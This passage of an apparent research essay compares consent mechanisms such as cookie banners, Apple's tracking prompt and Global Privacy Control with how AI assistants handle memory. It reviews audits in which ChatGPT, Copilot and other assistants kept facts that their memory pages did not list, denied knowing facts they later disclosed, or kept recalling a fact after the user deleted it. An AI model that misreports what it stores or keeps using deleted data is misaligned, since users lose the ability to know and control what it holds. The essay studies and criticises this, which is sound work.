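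Some visitors also misunderstood what they were choosing. Of the 94 people who answered a follow-up question about declining cookies, 28 thought declining would lock them out of the site. Of the 61 respondents who had clicked on the banner, 44 said it was distracting them from the page and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. The respondents volunteered for the survey, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people.

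*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined how common "dark patterns" were in consent pop-ups. These are layouts that steer people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. The study covered 680 of the most visited websites in the UK, which was then still subject to the GDPR, the EU data protection law that took effect in 2018. It checked three basic requirements: people had to take some action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could start ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three, and half had no button for refusing everything.

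The researchers then asked 40 people in the United States to install a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page increased consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes or companies on the first page reduced it by 8 to 20 points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of cases, and they chose particular purposes or companies in only 17 of their 1,280 answers.

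Nouwens and colleagues write that 25 participants' choices did not match their ideal privacy settings, but this appears to overstate the mismatch. Of those 25, 11 somewhat agreed that their choices matched, three were neutral, and 11 disagreed.

The sample was also small, young and highly educated. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) notes that participants in experiments of this kind may also click "accept" out of habit, or share data freely because they trust researchers to protect it. Both could inflate the overall consent rate, but neither explains why the same people consented more often when the "reject all" button was missing.

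Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) answer many of these doubts in *Designing Consent* with a larger and more realistic experiment. They gave 563 American Chrome users an extension that showed one of six banners, chosen at random, when they came to a new website. The extension passed their choices on to the site wherever it could, so the choices had real effects. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

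With a neutral banner, 61% of users accepted all cookies during ordinary browsing, 14% refused them all and 22% closed the banner without choosing. Moving "reject all" to a second screen reduced refusals by 9.4 percentage points, or about two-thirds. On the assigned sites, where people refused more often to begin with, the drop was 17.8 points. Hiding "accept all" instead reduced acceptance during ordinary browsing by 43 points. Changing the order or colour of the buttons, which added no clicks, shifted acceptance by less than four points.

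This study also contains the best evidence in the companies' favor. Most people accept cookies even when refusing is just as easy, so a high rate of consent does not necessarily mean that people were tricked. In a later version of the paper, Lin (2026) reports that participants' attitudes to privacy were similar to those in separate American and European samples.

However, companies can easily miscount the people who object to cookies. Just over half of the participants believed that closing a banner meant rejecting cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. After adjusting for what people thought they were doing, Farronato and colleagues estimate that 62% meant to accept all cookies during ordinary browsing and 30% meant to refuse them. A company that counted everyone who had not pressed "reject" as willing would be wrong about a large minority of its users.

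### Acting on what one knows

A person can read and understand a privacy notice and still not use what they learned. In *Sleights of Privacy*, Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments on how notices affect what people reveal about themselves. In one, people responded to how protective a notice seemed by comparison, even when the actual risk stayed the same. A mediocre policy can reassure someone who has just seen a worse one. In the other, simple misdirections unrelated to the risk weakened the notice's effect. Adjerid and colleagues doubt that notices alone can resolve privacy concerns.

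Perhaps the participants were easy to distract because they had little to lose. Someone who once lost a job over her medical history would probably remember a warning about health data for longer. The result is most convincing for people with mild or unsettled preferences, but such people may well be the majority. In *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein cite a body of research in which people are unsure of what they want and of the consequences of disclosing something.

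That uncertainty may also explain why people who say they value privacy still give information away freely. Researchers call this gap the "privacy paradox." Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that the behavior is not inconsistent, because people cannot tell what a disclosure will lead to. He therefore supports a right to be forgotten, which would let people revisit earlier disclosures once new risks become clear. If he is right, a user's openness with an assistant is poor evidence that she accepts everything it might do with what she tells it.

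Trying to fix this by giving people more control over the release of their information can backfire. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein found that more control could lead people to disclose more, an effect they called the control paradox. In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) suggest that control eases people's worries about privacy and so may encourage riskier disclosures.

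Disclosing more can be reasonable. People tell their doctors embarrassing things because they expect confidentiality, and they are usually better off for it. If a user can reliably delete what she writes, she has less to fear from writing it. The paradox is a problem when she controls less than she thinks. Because she can decide whether to release a fact, she may feel safe about what others do with it later, even though that is a different kind of control.

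### One assistant instead of a thousand websites

The reading burden mostly disappears when a person uses a single assistant. The 244 hours were spread over 1,462 websites, or ten minutes per policy, so even ten documents of that length about one product would take less than two hours. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend on something she uses every day, although she would have to check again when the company changed its features or moved its settings. Rational inattention is also a weaker explanation here, because learning about one product takes less time and matters more, especially if she discusses her health with it.

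The woman with the bowel disease can also learn what the assistant remembers through daily use. Cookies work out of sight, but if the assistant fills her shopping list with easily digested foods, she can guess that it remembers her illness. She is less likely to guess this when it recommends one job over another, since there could be many reasons for that recommendation.

Users of an AI assistant with memory should not face the repeated requests that make cookie banners tiresome. A memory setting is more like a browser-wide privacy setting, which 62% of participants in a study by Farronato and colleagues preferred to answering banners site by site. The researchers estimate that a browser-wide setting would leave people about $3.70 a week better off than even the best-designed banners would, mainly by saving them time. One decision made with some care could therefore reflect what a user wants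 better than hundreds of hurried ones.

In the first experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), many participants agreed to every request, whatever its design. When the layout favoured refusal instead, about ten times as many people varied their answers. The study suggests that years of cookie banners may have conditioned people to agree automatically, and they could easily answer an assistant's question about memory the same way.

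Defaults and extra clicks should affect choices about AI memory almost as much as they affect choices on cookie banners. Their effect does not seem to depend on how often people face a choice, since Farronato and colleagues found no significant difference between showing banners at most every ten minutes and at most every hour. Google uses both when it turns Gemini's memory on in advance and puts the switch in a settings menu. The number of people who leave memory on is therefore very weak evidence of how many want it. If Google instead showed every new user two equally prominent buttons, many would probably still choose memory, and their choice would be much stronger evidence that they want it.

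If half of the participants were wrong about what happens when they close a banner, users will probably also misunderstand an "off" switch that stops new memories in one product and erases old ones in another. Experience may not correct this misunderstanding, because an assistant that no longer mentions a fact may have deleted it or may just not have needed it.

Distraction is likely to be a bigger problem with memory than with websites, where a banner appears when the site wants to start tracking. The woman could know all about her assistant's memory and still not think of it while writing to her manager. Claude's notice about sensitive topics comes at a better moment, but it appears only the first time.

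The control paradox may also apply to assistants, although these experiments did not involve them. Google's promise that "you remain in control" could encourage people to write more freely. Whether that harms them depends on how well the controls work. For example, a user may confide in ChatGPT because she can delete the chat afterwards, without realising that a saved memory of what she wrote can remain.

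## Evidence that awareness and controls can protect people

Privacy policies and cookie banners mostly fail, but some other ways of informing people and giving them a choice have changed what companies do. The best-documented case in digital privacy is the prompt Apple added to iPhones in 2021, which asks users whether an app may track them across other companies' apps and websites.

### Apple's tracking prompt

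Since 26 April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency system has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Users can allow tracking or ask the app not to track them. If they refuse, the app receives only zeros in place of the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the same device in different apps.

Before the change, apps could read the identifier unless the user found the setting that stopped them. By March 2022, only 17% of iPhone users had opted in to tracking, according to a figure cited in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023). More recent figures are higher. Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* gives 35% for the second quarter of 2025, and PPC Land (2026) reports an Adjust figure of 38% for the first quarter of 2026. AppsFlyer's figures for 2025 are just under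 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. Adjust and AppsFlyer both sell measurement tools to advertisers. Adjust counts only people who saw the prompt, so its rates are hard to compare with the 17%.

Adjust's rates ranged from 14% for education apps to 50% for sports games. This could mean people weigh the request differently for different apps, though some apps also show their own screen first to encourage agreement.

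Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues (2022), in *Goodbye Tracking?*, tested whether refusing tracking works. They took about 1,700 apps from the UK App Store, in versions from before and after Apple required apps to ask permission to track users, and recorded what each version sent over the internet. They ran the older versions on a phone that allowed tracking and the newer ones on a phone set to refuse it. Of the older versions, 26% sent out the advertising identifier, while none of the newer ones did.

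Other kinds of tracking continued. The typical app still contained three tracking libraries, which are ready-made code that reports to advertising and analytics companies. Nine apps obtained a shared identifier from a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, which seems to have derived it from details of the phone, a practice Apple forbids. The researchers told Apple in November 2021, but some of the apps were still fetching an identifier the following February.

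Apple had also introduced privacy labels, on which developers declare what data their apps collect, but the phone does not enforce them. Of the apps labeled as collecting no data, 80% contained at least one tracking library, and 69% contacted a known tracking address as soon as they started. The labels depended on developers being honest and knowing what their own code did, whereas the phone could withhold the identifier from everyone.

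Much of the protection required no decision by the user. About 51% of the newer apps contained code to read the identifier, but only 25% declared that they might ask for permission. On an up-to-date phone, apps without that declaration could not read the identifier, which protected even people who had never heard of tracking.

The change also seems to have reduced fraud. Bian and colleagues compared American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users, since Apple's policy did not affect Android phones. For every additional ten percentage points of iPhone users, complaints to the US consumer finance regulator were 6.1% lower after the change than they would otherwise have been. Areas with many iPhones are probably richer, but complaints had followed similar trends in both kinds of area before the change. The drop came mainly from complaints about misused personal data, such as identity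 theft, while complaints about mortgages and student loans hardly changed. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce this pattern.

App developers adapted without much damage to the market. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer new apps appeared immediately after Apple introduced the framework, but the numbers recovered within weeks. Updates and average ratings barely changed. The researchers could not see developers' profits, so some developers may have lost money and carried on.

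Competition authorities object to how Apple runs the system. France fined the company €150 million in 2025, although, as the Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* explains, the regulator accepted the aim of protecting privacy. It had three complaints:

- Apple's prompt did not produce valid consent under French law, so app makers had to show a consent request of their own as well.
- A user could refuse tracking once but had to agree to it twice.
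- Apple at first asked no permission for personalised advertising in its own apps, and later asked only once.

The wording also favoured refusal. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the United States and Britain either the prompt that Apple requires of other companies or the one it uses for its own advertising. Agreement was 12.4 percentage points lower with the prompt for other companies. Two of the researchers work for Meta, which has a commercial interest in the result, but the study assigned the prompts at random. If the difference carries over to real phones, Adjust's 38% opt-in rate would rise to about half with Apple's gentler wording. Low opt-in rates therefore overstate objection to tracking, just as high acceptance rates on badly designed cookie banners overstate support for it.

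In August 2026, Apple agreed with Germany's competition authority to make the prompt neutral. PPC Land reports that Apple will remove the warning hand and the word "tracking", and that app makers will have up to 4,000 characters, instead of a sentence or two, to explain why they want the data. PPC Land describes the settlement as covering Germany only, while Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* reports that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests. That would be a pity, because people can answer the present prompt in a couple of seconds, and 4,000 characters is about the length of a short privacy policy.

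### Refusing many companies at once

Even a good prompt becomes tiresome if every company shows one. The US National Do Not Call Registry, which the Federal Trade Commission opened in 2003, lets people refuse most sales calls with a single registration. Telemarketers must remove registered numbers from their lists at least every 31 days or risk large fines. The 2009 *Economic Report of the President* cited a survey in which people who signed up said their sales calls fell from about 30 a month to six. These were their own estimates, but misremembering is unlikely to explain such a large drop. By 2024, the registry held more than 250 million numbers.

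The do-not-call registry succeeded without a protective default, since companies may call anyone who hasn't registered. Signing up took a minute, and people already knew they disliked the calls. They could also tell whether registering had worked, because a company that ignored the registry had to call someone who had refused, and that person could report it. The registry has done much less against fraudsters, who can fake their numbers and call cheaply from abroad. It restrains businesses with a reputation and money to lose, which the large AI companies also have.

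Global Privacy Control is an attempt to do the same for websites. A user switches it on once, in her browser or with an add-on, and it sends each site she visits a request not to sell or share her personal information. California law requires businesses to honor the request, but many appear not to.

Researchers can check some sites by reading a flag that records whether the visitor has opted out. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* reported an early test in which only 54 of 464 sites with such a flag (12%) opted the user out. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that, among sites that showed signs of selling or sharing data, 44% did so in December 2023 and 45% in April 2024. The samples differ, so compliance may not have improved as much as the figures suggest. Only about a third of the sites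 that seemed to sell or share data had a flag, and the flag doesn't show whether a site that recorded an opt-out stopped selling or sharing the data.

Other tests looked at what happened after the signal. *Many Companies May Be Ignoring Opt-Out Requests Under State Privacy Laws*, a study of 40 online retailers by Consumer Reports and Wesleyan University researchers, found that 12 still appeared to show shoppers targeted ads on other websites. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026) reports that the auditing firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian internet address and found that Google went on tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. Google replied that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products, and Microsoft that some of its cookies are necessary for operations. Both replies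 could be partly right, since a cookie does not prove that a company sold anything. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out that webXray also has an interest in finding violations, because it markets its tool to lawyers who sue over them.

The browser signal is at least as easy to use as the Do Not Call Registry, and both have legal force. But users cannot see which sites ignore the signal, so they have nothing to report, and regulators have to find violations themselves. California has done so in a few cases, fining Sephora $1.2 million in 2022 and Disney $2.75 million in February 2026, according to The Record. A California rule that took effect this year partly addresses the problem by requiring sites to tell users that they have received the opt-out, according to a compliance firm quoted by Cloud Four. Users still have to trust the sites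 to act on it.

### Disclosure that changes the product

A notice can protect people who never read it if companies improve what they sell to look better. Restaurant hygiene grades became the standard example. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display, near the entrance, an A, B or C from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. They argued that customers moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain all of the improvement, so restaurants must also have become cleaner.

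The hospital figures mattered because inspection scores alone are weak evidence. Inspectors who know that one point separates an A from a B may score generously, which would raise scores without making kitchens cleaner. But using better data and methods, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found no evidence that the grades had reduced hospital admissions. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began, so illness there was bound to fall afterwards. When they ran the same comparison on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect.

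Restaurant grades may still have improved some kitchens, because customers see them when deciding where to eat and inspectors, not restaurants, assign them. But the best-known evidence that grades prevented illness no longer holds, and anyone who cites Los Angeles as proof that disclosure works should say so.

Trans-fat labels have a better record. Trans fats, which come mainly from industrially hardened oils, raise the risk of heart disease. US rules required packaged foods to list them from January 2006. Shangguan and colleagues (2019), in a meta-analysis of food labelling, estimated that labels reduced the amount of trans fat in products by about 64%, but had much smaller effects on what shoppers chose. Companies had to change their recipes to list zero trans fat, which benefited everyone who bought the products, including people who never read the labels.

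Besides labels, producers faced pressure from lawsuits and news reports, which had made trans fats notorious, and from New York City, which restricted them in restaurants soon after the labels appeared. Labels could show zero trans fat for a food with less than half a gram per serving, so some producers only had to get below that limit. In 2015, the Food and Drug Administration decided that the oils responsible were no longer generally recognised as safe and gave manufacturers a few years to remove them. Labelling had achieved a great deal by then, but the regulator did not consider it enough.

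A similar label for assistants would need a figure that companies could compete to lower, such as the share of memory entries that users never asked for. No such figure exists, and telling users on a help page that an assistant "may remember details" gives a company no reason to store fewer details.

### Explaining why someone sees an advertisement

Awareness can also change how people respond to a particular message. In experiments, Kim, Barasz and John showed people identical advertisements with different explanations of why they were seeing them. The Intercept reports that in one experiment with 449 participants, people who learned that the advertiser had tracked them across other websites were about 24% less interested in buying from the advertiser or visiting it. In another, interest fell by 17% when people learned that the company had inferred something about them. Explanations that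 mentioned only activity on the same site, or facts that people had supplied themselves, did not have this effect.

So the participants objected to personalisation when information had reached the advertiser by a route they found unacceptable, but not in general. In field experiments on a loyalty-programme website, which shoppers had reason to trust, Kim and her colleagues found that an acceptable explanation made recommendations more effective.

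An assistant's memory is hard to place on this scale. The woman with the bowel disease told the assistant about it herself, and the information never left the service, which should make its use more acceptable. But she mentioned it to explain two absences, and the assistant used it to recommend a job. If a line under the recommendation told her that her illness had influenced it, she could decide whether it should have. She might also reject good advice because the reminder annoyed her. The experiments measured people's interest in an advertisement, which can fall without any improvement in their judgment of it.

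These results also give companies a reason to keep explanations vague. John told The Intercept that firms have a disincentive to reveal practices their customers would dislike. A company with nothing embarrassing to hide has less to fear from explaining its practices and may even gain from it, but companies are least likely to volunteer an explanation when their users most need one.

### Teaching people where the settings are

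In *I Know I’m Being Observed*, Smith, Carson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a video could get people to use Facebook's advertising settings. They assigned 127 Facebook users at an American university to one of three videos, each four or five minutes long. The first told a story about a student who missed job advertisements, perhaps because of the university's religious affiliation, and then showed viewers how to limit such targeting. The second personalised the first by adding the interests that Facebook had attached to the viewer's account. The third was a nature film about Antarctica.

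Everyone then visited their own advertising settings, with help if they needed it. Over the next ten weeks, the odds of changing at least one setting were 3.6 times as high for people who had seen the story as for those who had watched the nature film, and 6.46 times as high for those who had seen the personalised version. The difference between the two versions of the story could be due to chance. At least half of the people who changed something did so only after leaving the laboratory, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers.

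The nature-film group had also found the settings page, but knowing where the switch was did not prompt many of them to use it. The other groups had also learned of a consequence they could imagine happening to them. In a small pilot, a version that described the risk only in general terms convinced none of the four people who watched it.

After watching the videos, people also reacted to about a third fewer posts, and some reported avoiding Facebook, though the settings were meant to let them use it with less worry. The story without the personal data mainly led people to block advertisements on sensitive topics. Smith and colleagues call this fairly superficial, because it changes which advertisements people see but not how the company uses their data. The study, which Meta partly funded, was small, nearly all its participants were students, and more than a third of each group missed the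 one-month follow-up.

A similar lesson about memory would be easy to make. A user who saw her own entries, and an example of one appearing in a message to a landlord, would probably be more likely to review them than someone who had read that memory "helps personalise responses". Assistants could show the lesson the first time they used an entry about health.

### How a memory switch compares

Four conditions recur in the cases that worked, although none of the cases meets them all equally well.

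| Condition | Where it helped | An assistant's memory switch |
|---|---|---|
| A simple choice at the right moment | Apple's prompt appears before an app can read the identifier. | The switch is simple but usually sits in a settings menu. Claude shows a notice the first time it leaves out a sensitive fact. |
| A neutral default | Silence gives an iPhone app no permission to track. | Gemini and Claude start with memory on, though Claude leaves out sensitive topics. |
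| Enforcement by someone other than the user | The iPhone withholds the identifier, and the Federal Trade Commission fines telemarketers. | The company that keeps the memory also operates the switch. |
| A visible result | People on the Do Not Call Registry get fewer calls. | The assistant may mention a remembered fact, or use it without any sign. |

The default seems the easiest condition to do without, at least when people already dislike a practice and can refuse it in a minute, as with sales calls. This is less true of memory, which many users enjoy and few have thought about, so more of them will keep whatever setting they are given.

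Enforcement is harder to replace. Apple's tracking prompt and its privacy labels reached the same users at about the same time, but only the prompt, which the phone enforced, kept protecting them. Global Privacy Control is a simple switch backed by law, yet sites still ignore it when nobody checks whether they comply.

Apple's example also transfers less well to AI assistants than it first appears, because Apple was restraining other companies. Its definition of tracking covers data combined across different companies or passed to data brokers, but excludes a company's use of data from its own services. Kollnig and colleagues contrast this with the definition from the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, which includes any use of data outside the context in which it was collected. An assistant that carries information about an illness from a user's email into their job search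 might be tracking them under the Consortium's definition, but not under Apple's.

An AI company could still meet the first two conditions by asking the user a short question before memory first stores something, with two equally prominent options, and saving nothing until the user chooses one. It could make the result visible by marking each response that drew on memory.

A memory control could not provide independent enforcement by itself. Kollnig and colleagues could check Apple's promise because apps had to send the advertising identifier over a network, where the researchers could watch for it. An assistant's memory stays on the company's own servers, so an outsider who turns it off can check little beyond what the settings page shows and what the assistant says next.

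## What users can see, change and delete in assistant memory

Some researchers nevertheless study what assistants store by asking users to donate copies of their data. Others open accounts for invented people, tell an assistant about those people's lives and later test what it kept. Their results are relevant to whether users can understand what an assistant stores about them and whether the company complies when they refuse.

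### Who writes the entries

European law entitles people to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories that 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, had requested and donated to research. Of these users, 65 had saved memories, with 2,050 entries in total.

The researchers searched the user's message before each entry for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to find out who had initiated the entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a detected request, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. A word search can miss an unusually worded request or mistake a remark about saving money for one, but it would have to miss hundreds of requests to raise that share substantially. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* found almost the same pattern in 7,051 entries from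 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. There, 95% of entries followed no detectable command, even though the search allowed for misspellings and covered four languages.

Users may still welcome entries that the assistant adds on its own. Few people want to dictate every note, and a good human assistant also writes things down without being told. But a user who believes that ChatGPT saves only what she asks it to save, as one of OpenAI's help pages implied, has agreed only to the entries she requests. For the people in this study, those made up about 4% of the list.

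To assess how sensitive the entries were, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each one using the GDPR's definitions of personal data. It found personal data in 28% of entries and put 7% in the law's "special categories", which include health, religion and sexual orientation. It also found that 35% of users had something about their health in memory. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information on its own initiative.

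These labels are the least reliable part of the study. When two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time but with the model only 74% of the time on average, so the true share of entries with personal data could be well above or below 28%. The figures for users are even less reliable, because one mislabelled entry is enough for a user to be counted. Read literally, the GDPR's definition of personal data covers any information about an identifiable person, which would include nearly every entry. The model seems to have applied it more narrowly, mainly to names and to details of people's economic and social position.

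The labels for psychological information are more reliable. The model labelled 52% of entries as containing such information, and its labels matched the researchers' 93% of the time. Much of this information is less intimate than the word "psychological" suggests, since nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded "desires", a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. However, one entry noted a user's fear of failure in career decisions, which is much more revealing than a wish for shorter emails.

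Most entries were accurate. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appeared somewhere in the user's messages or earlier memories. The paper's abstract presents this average as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said. A long history contains most common words, so the overlap tends to rise with the history's length whether or not the entry is faithful. The average overlap with only the message that prompted the entry was 47%.

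GPT-4o's ratings of whether each entry followed from the user's history are a better guide. It rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased and 14% as reasonable inferences, leaving 9% with weak or no support. Some of those may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not access. Others came from reading too much into a question, as when a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. ChatGPT could similarly record an illness as the user's own when the user had asked about a friend's.

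An entry can also be accurate when it is saved and misleading later. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* describes complaints, such as a cough with an evening fever, being stored as lasting facts about the user. Its headline figure, that 41% of memory entries contain health information, is doubtful because the model that produced it also gave 82% of entries the score reserved for text with no personal health data. Most of the 41% consists of details such as age and occupation. Symptoms, stigmatised conditions and clinical identifiers together make up less than 5% of the entries, though that is still more than 300 entries in a group of 766 people.

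### What users know about their own memory

Donated logs show what ChatGPT saved but not what people knew about it, so *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* goes beyond its data when it concludes that users were unaware. However, when its researchers tried ChatGPT themselves, they noticed that the "memory updated" message did not appear every time the system saved something. A person who relied on that message would undercount the saved memories.

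In *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Most had used assistants for more than a year, and several worked in software or assistive technology. A hard-of-hearing ChatGPT user aged 65 to 74 learned during the interview that assistants keep memory. Another participant had memory turned on but had never looked at it. A third regularly asks each assistant what it knows, finds the answer about 90% right and corrects the rest.

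These twelve people show that regular use is a poor sign of awareness of memory, even in a group with more technical experience than most, but they are too few to show how common ignorance of it is. A company that sees someone return every day can't tell from that whether she checks her memory entries or has never heard of them.

Seven of the 12 participants were glad to be remembered, mainly because it spared them from explaining their disability again. Their complaints were about misapplied facts. One wheelchair user had mentioned that caregivers prepare things in the morning. Now, whenever the assistant suggests a glass of water before bed, it adds that the caregivers should loosen the bottle cap. The user has given up correcting it and scrolls past the line. Another participant does research for clients, and an assistant began recording the clients' organisations as the participant's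 employers.

The person with the bottle caps knows about the memory, understands roughly how it works and can correct it, but doing so takes more effort than the annoyance is worth. Leaving the memory uncorrected may not mean accepting it, since the same person might object strongly if the stray fact were more embarrassing.

The interviewer also described some possible controls. Eight participants discussed a setting on each message that would decide whether the assistant remembered it, and four of them rejected it. One explained that nobody can define in advance when a fact will be relevant. All five participants who discussed a visible record of stored information, or of where an answer's information came from, liked the idea, and one said they might use the assistant more if they could see what it would save. Such a record helps only if it is complete. Because the interviewer proposed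 these controls, polite approval is weak evidence, and the refusals are stronger evidence.

### What the memory page leaves out

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) compared what five assistants stored with what those assistants let users see. In June and July 2026, they tested free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, an AI companion app. They invented two people and gave each made-up values for 83 attributes, from a favourite food to a medical condition, a credit score and a criminal record. They chose unusual values that an assistant would be unlikely to guess.

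A program then played each person in ordinary conversations. It mentioned the facts while asking for help with tasks such as emails and budgets, but never told the assistant to remember anything. Afterwards, the researchers deleted the chats but not the saved memories. To check what remained, they read the memory page if there was one, asked the assistant what it remembered about the person, and asked about each attribute by name.

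For ChatGPT, 67 of the 83 attributes turned up in at least one of these checks, but the memory page listed only 33 of them. A user who read every entry on the page and deleted the ones she disliked would never have come across the other 34, about half of what the researchers could show ChatGPT had kept.

| Assistant | Attributes found by any check (of 83) | On the memory page | Found by specific questions | Specific questions minus page, in percentage points |
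|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 59 | 31.3 |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 40 | 9.6 |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 29 | 34.9 |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 25 | 30.1 |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 21 | 0.0 |

On average, specific questions uncovered 21.2 percentage points more of the 83 attributes than the memory page did. The abstract's looser wording, that the page showed about 20% less than the assistant stored, makes the gap sound smaller than it was. For Gemini and Copilot, the page showed none of the attributes. Claude's page listed as many attributes as the specific questions found, but all the checks together found five more, so the two sets were not identical.

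Asking the assistant a general question was no substitute for checking the page. When asked "What do you remember about me?", ChatGPT revealed 26 attributes and Claude only five. Specific questions worked better, but inconsistently. ChatGPT revealed 59 attributes at least once in response to them, but only 35% of its answers gave the right value. Copilot denied knowing one persona's date of birth, then disclosed it in reply to a different request. So a user who asks whether the assistant knows about her illness can't rely much on a "no".

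ChatGPT's page of saved memories was never meant to cover chat-history recall, so the missing facts do not prove that there is a second, secret list. For chats that still exist, OpenAI could fairly reply that users know these chats may inform answers. In the audit, however, the researchers had already deleted the chats, so ChatGPT was drawing on something that remained after the deletion.

OpenAI's *Dreaming* suggests what that might have been. "Dreaming" is the company's name for a background process that builds memory from many conversations at once. It has supplemented saved memories since April 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing a more capable version, first to paying users in the United States and over the following weeks to free users and other countries. Jarin and colleagues ran their tests during those weeks and do not mention the change, so it is unclear which version their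 accounts had. Their exact numbers for ChatGPT may no longer hold.

However, the new design does not promise a complete list. Users get a summary page with, in OpenAI's words, "the highlights of what ChatGPT knows about you". For more detail, they are meant to ask the model, a method that proved erratic in the audit. According to *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, by September ChatGPT no longer showed individual entries by default, and the file users can download no longer seemed to contain them either. If so, researchers could not repeat the study by Dash and colleagues on current accounts.

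A summary does have advantages over a full list. People are more likely to read a page of prose than several hundred notes, and they can correct it or tell ChatGPT when to raise a subject. ChatGPT's memory sources feature also lets users see, edit or delete the information behind a personalised answer, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. This could help the woman with the bowel disease more than any settings page, but she would find out that the assistant had remembered the fact only after it had used it, and only if the list of sources was complete.

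### Deleting everything and asking again

Jarin and colleagues next deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, following each company's instructions, and waited 48 hours before repeating their questions. They did this for accounts with ordinary conversations and for accounts where the invented person had pasted in documents containing phrases such as "remember this". The table shows what share of the answers to specific questions contained the right value.

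| Assistant | Ordinary chats: chats deleted, saved memories kept | Ordinary chats: both deleted | Pasted documents: both deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% |

After ordinary conversations, deletion removed almost everything in Claude and Gemini, little in ChatGPT, and almost nothing in Copilot. The facts that ChatGPT still disclosed included ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. If the woman in the running example had deleted every chat and every saved memory, ChatGPT might still have disclosed facts from them two days later.

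The differences between assistants are less certain than they appear in the table. With only two invented people, a few attributes that happen to survive can change a percentage a lot. Copilot's result fell from 23.8% to 1.9% when the facts came from pasted documents, which is hard to explain if its delete button simply works or doesn't. Gemini's zero is also odd, because its option for deleting memories was unavailable and the researchers could only delete the chats, as they had before the earlier questions. The 48-hour wait may account for the improvement, in which case some of what remained in ChatGPT and Copilot might also have disappeared with more time.

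Some correct answers may have been guesses. An assistant has a fair chance of guessing someone's gender or marital status, and asking the same questions in new accounts without those facts would show how often it guesses correctly. Guessing can't explain how ChatGPT disclosed colitis or the approval of a particular work visa. The grading is less of a concern, because GPT-4.1, which graded the answers, agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500.

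When an assistant repeats a deleted fact only to the person who deleted it, the failure is less harmful than a leak because nobody new learns the fact. But people share accounts, so someone else may see it, and a fact that the assistant can still retrieve can still shape its advice. The affected users also had not given permission for the assistant to keep using the fact, because they refused as completely as the settings allowed and the refusal did not take effect.

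### Why a deleted fact can survive

If a woman tells an assistant about her illness and the assistant mentions it in later conversations, each of those conversations also contains a record of it. Even if she deletes the saved memory entry and the original chat, the system could write a new entry from any of the others.

Copies of what ChatGPT remembers can be stored in several places. OpenAI advises a user who wants to remove remembered information to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files in her library and connected apps. The deletion can then take time to reach every part of the system. According to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an app stops ChatGPT from fetching new data from it but doesn't delete past conversations that used the data. A user who unlinks her email account might reasonably assume that those conversations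 are deleted too.

Jarin and colleagues, three specialists following the official instructions, used the buttons for deleting all chats and all saved memories. They may have missed the background summary, if their accounts had one. If so, the result is stronger evidence that it is hard to find everything that needs deleting than that the delete function is broken.

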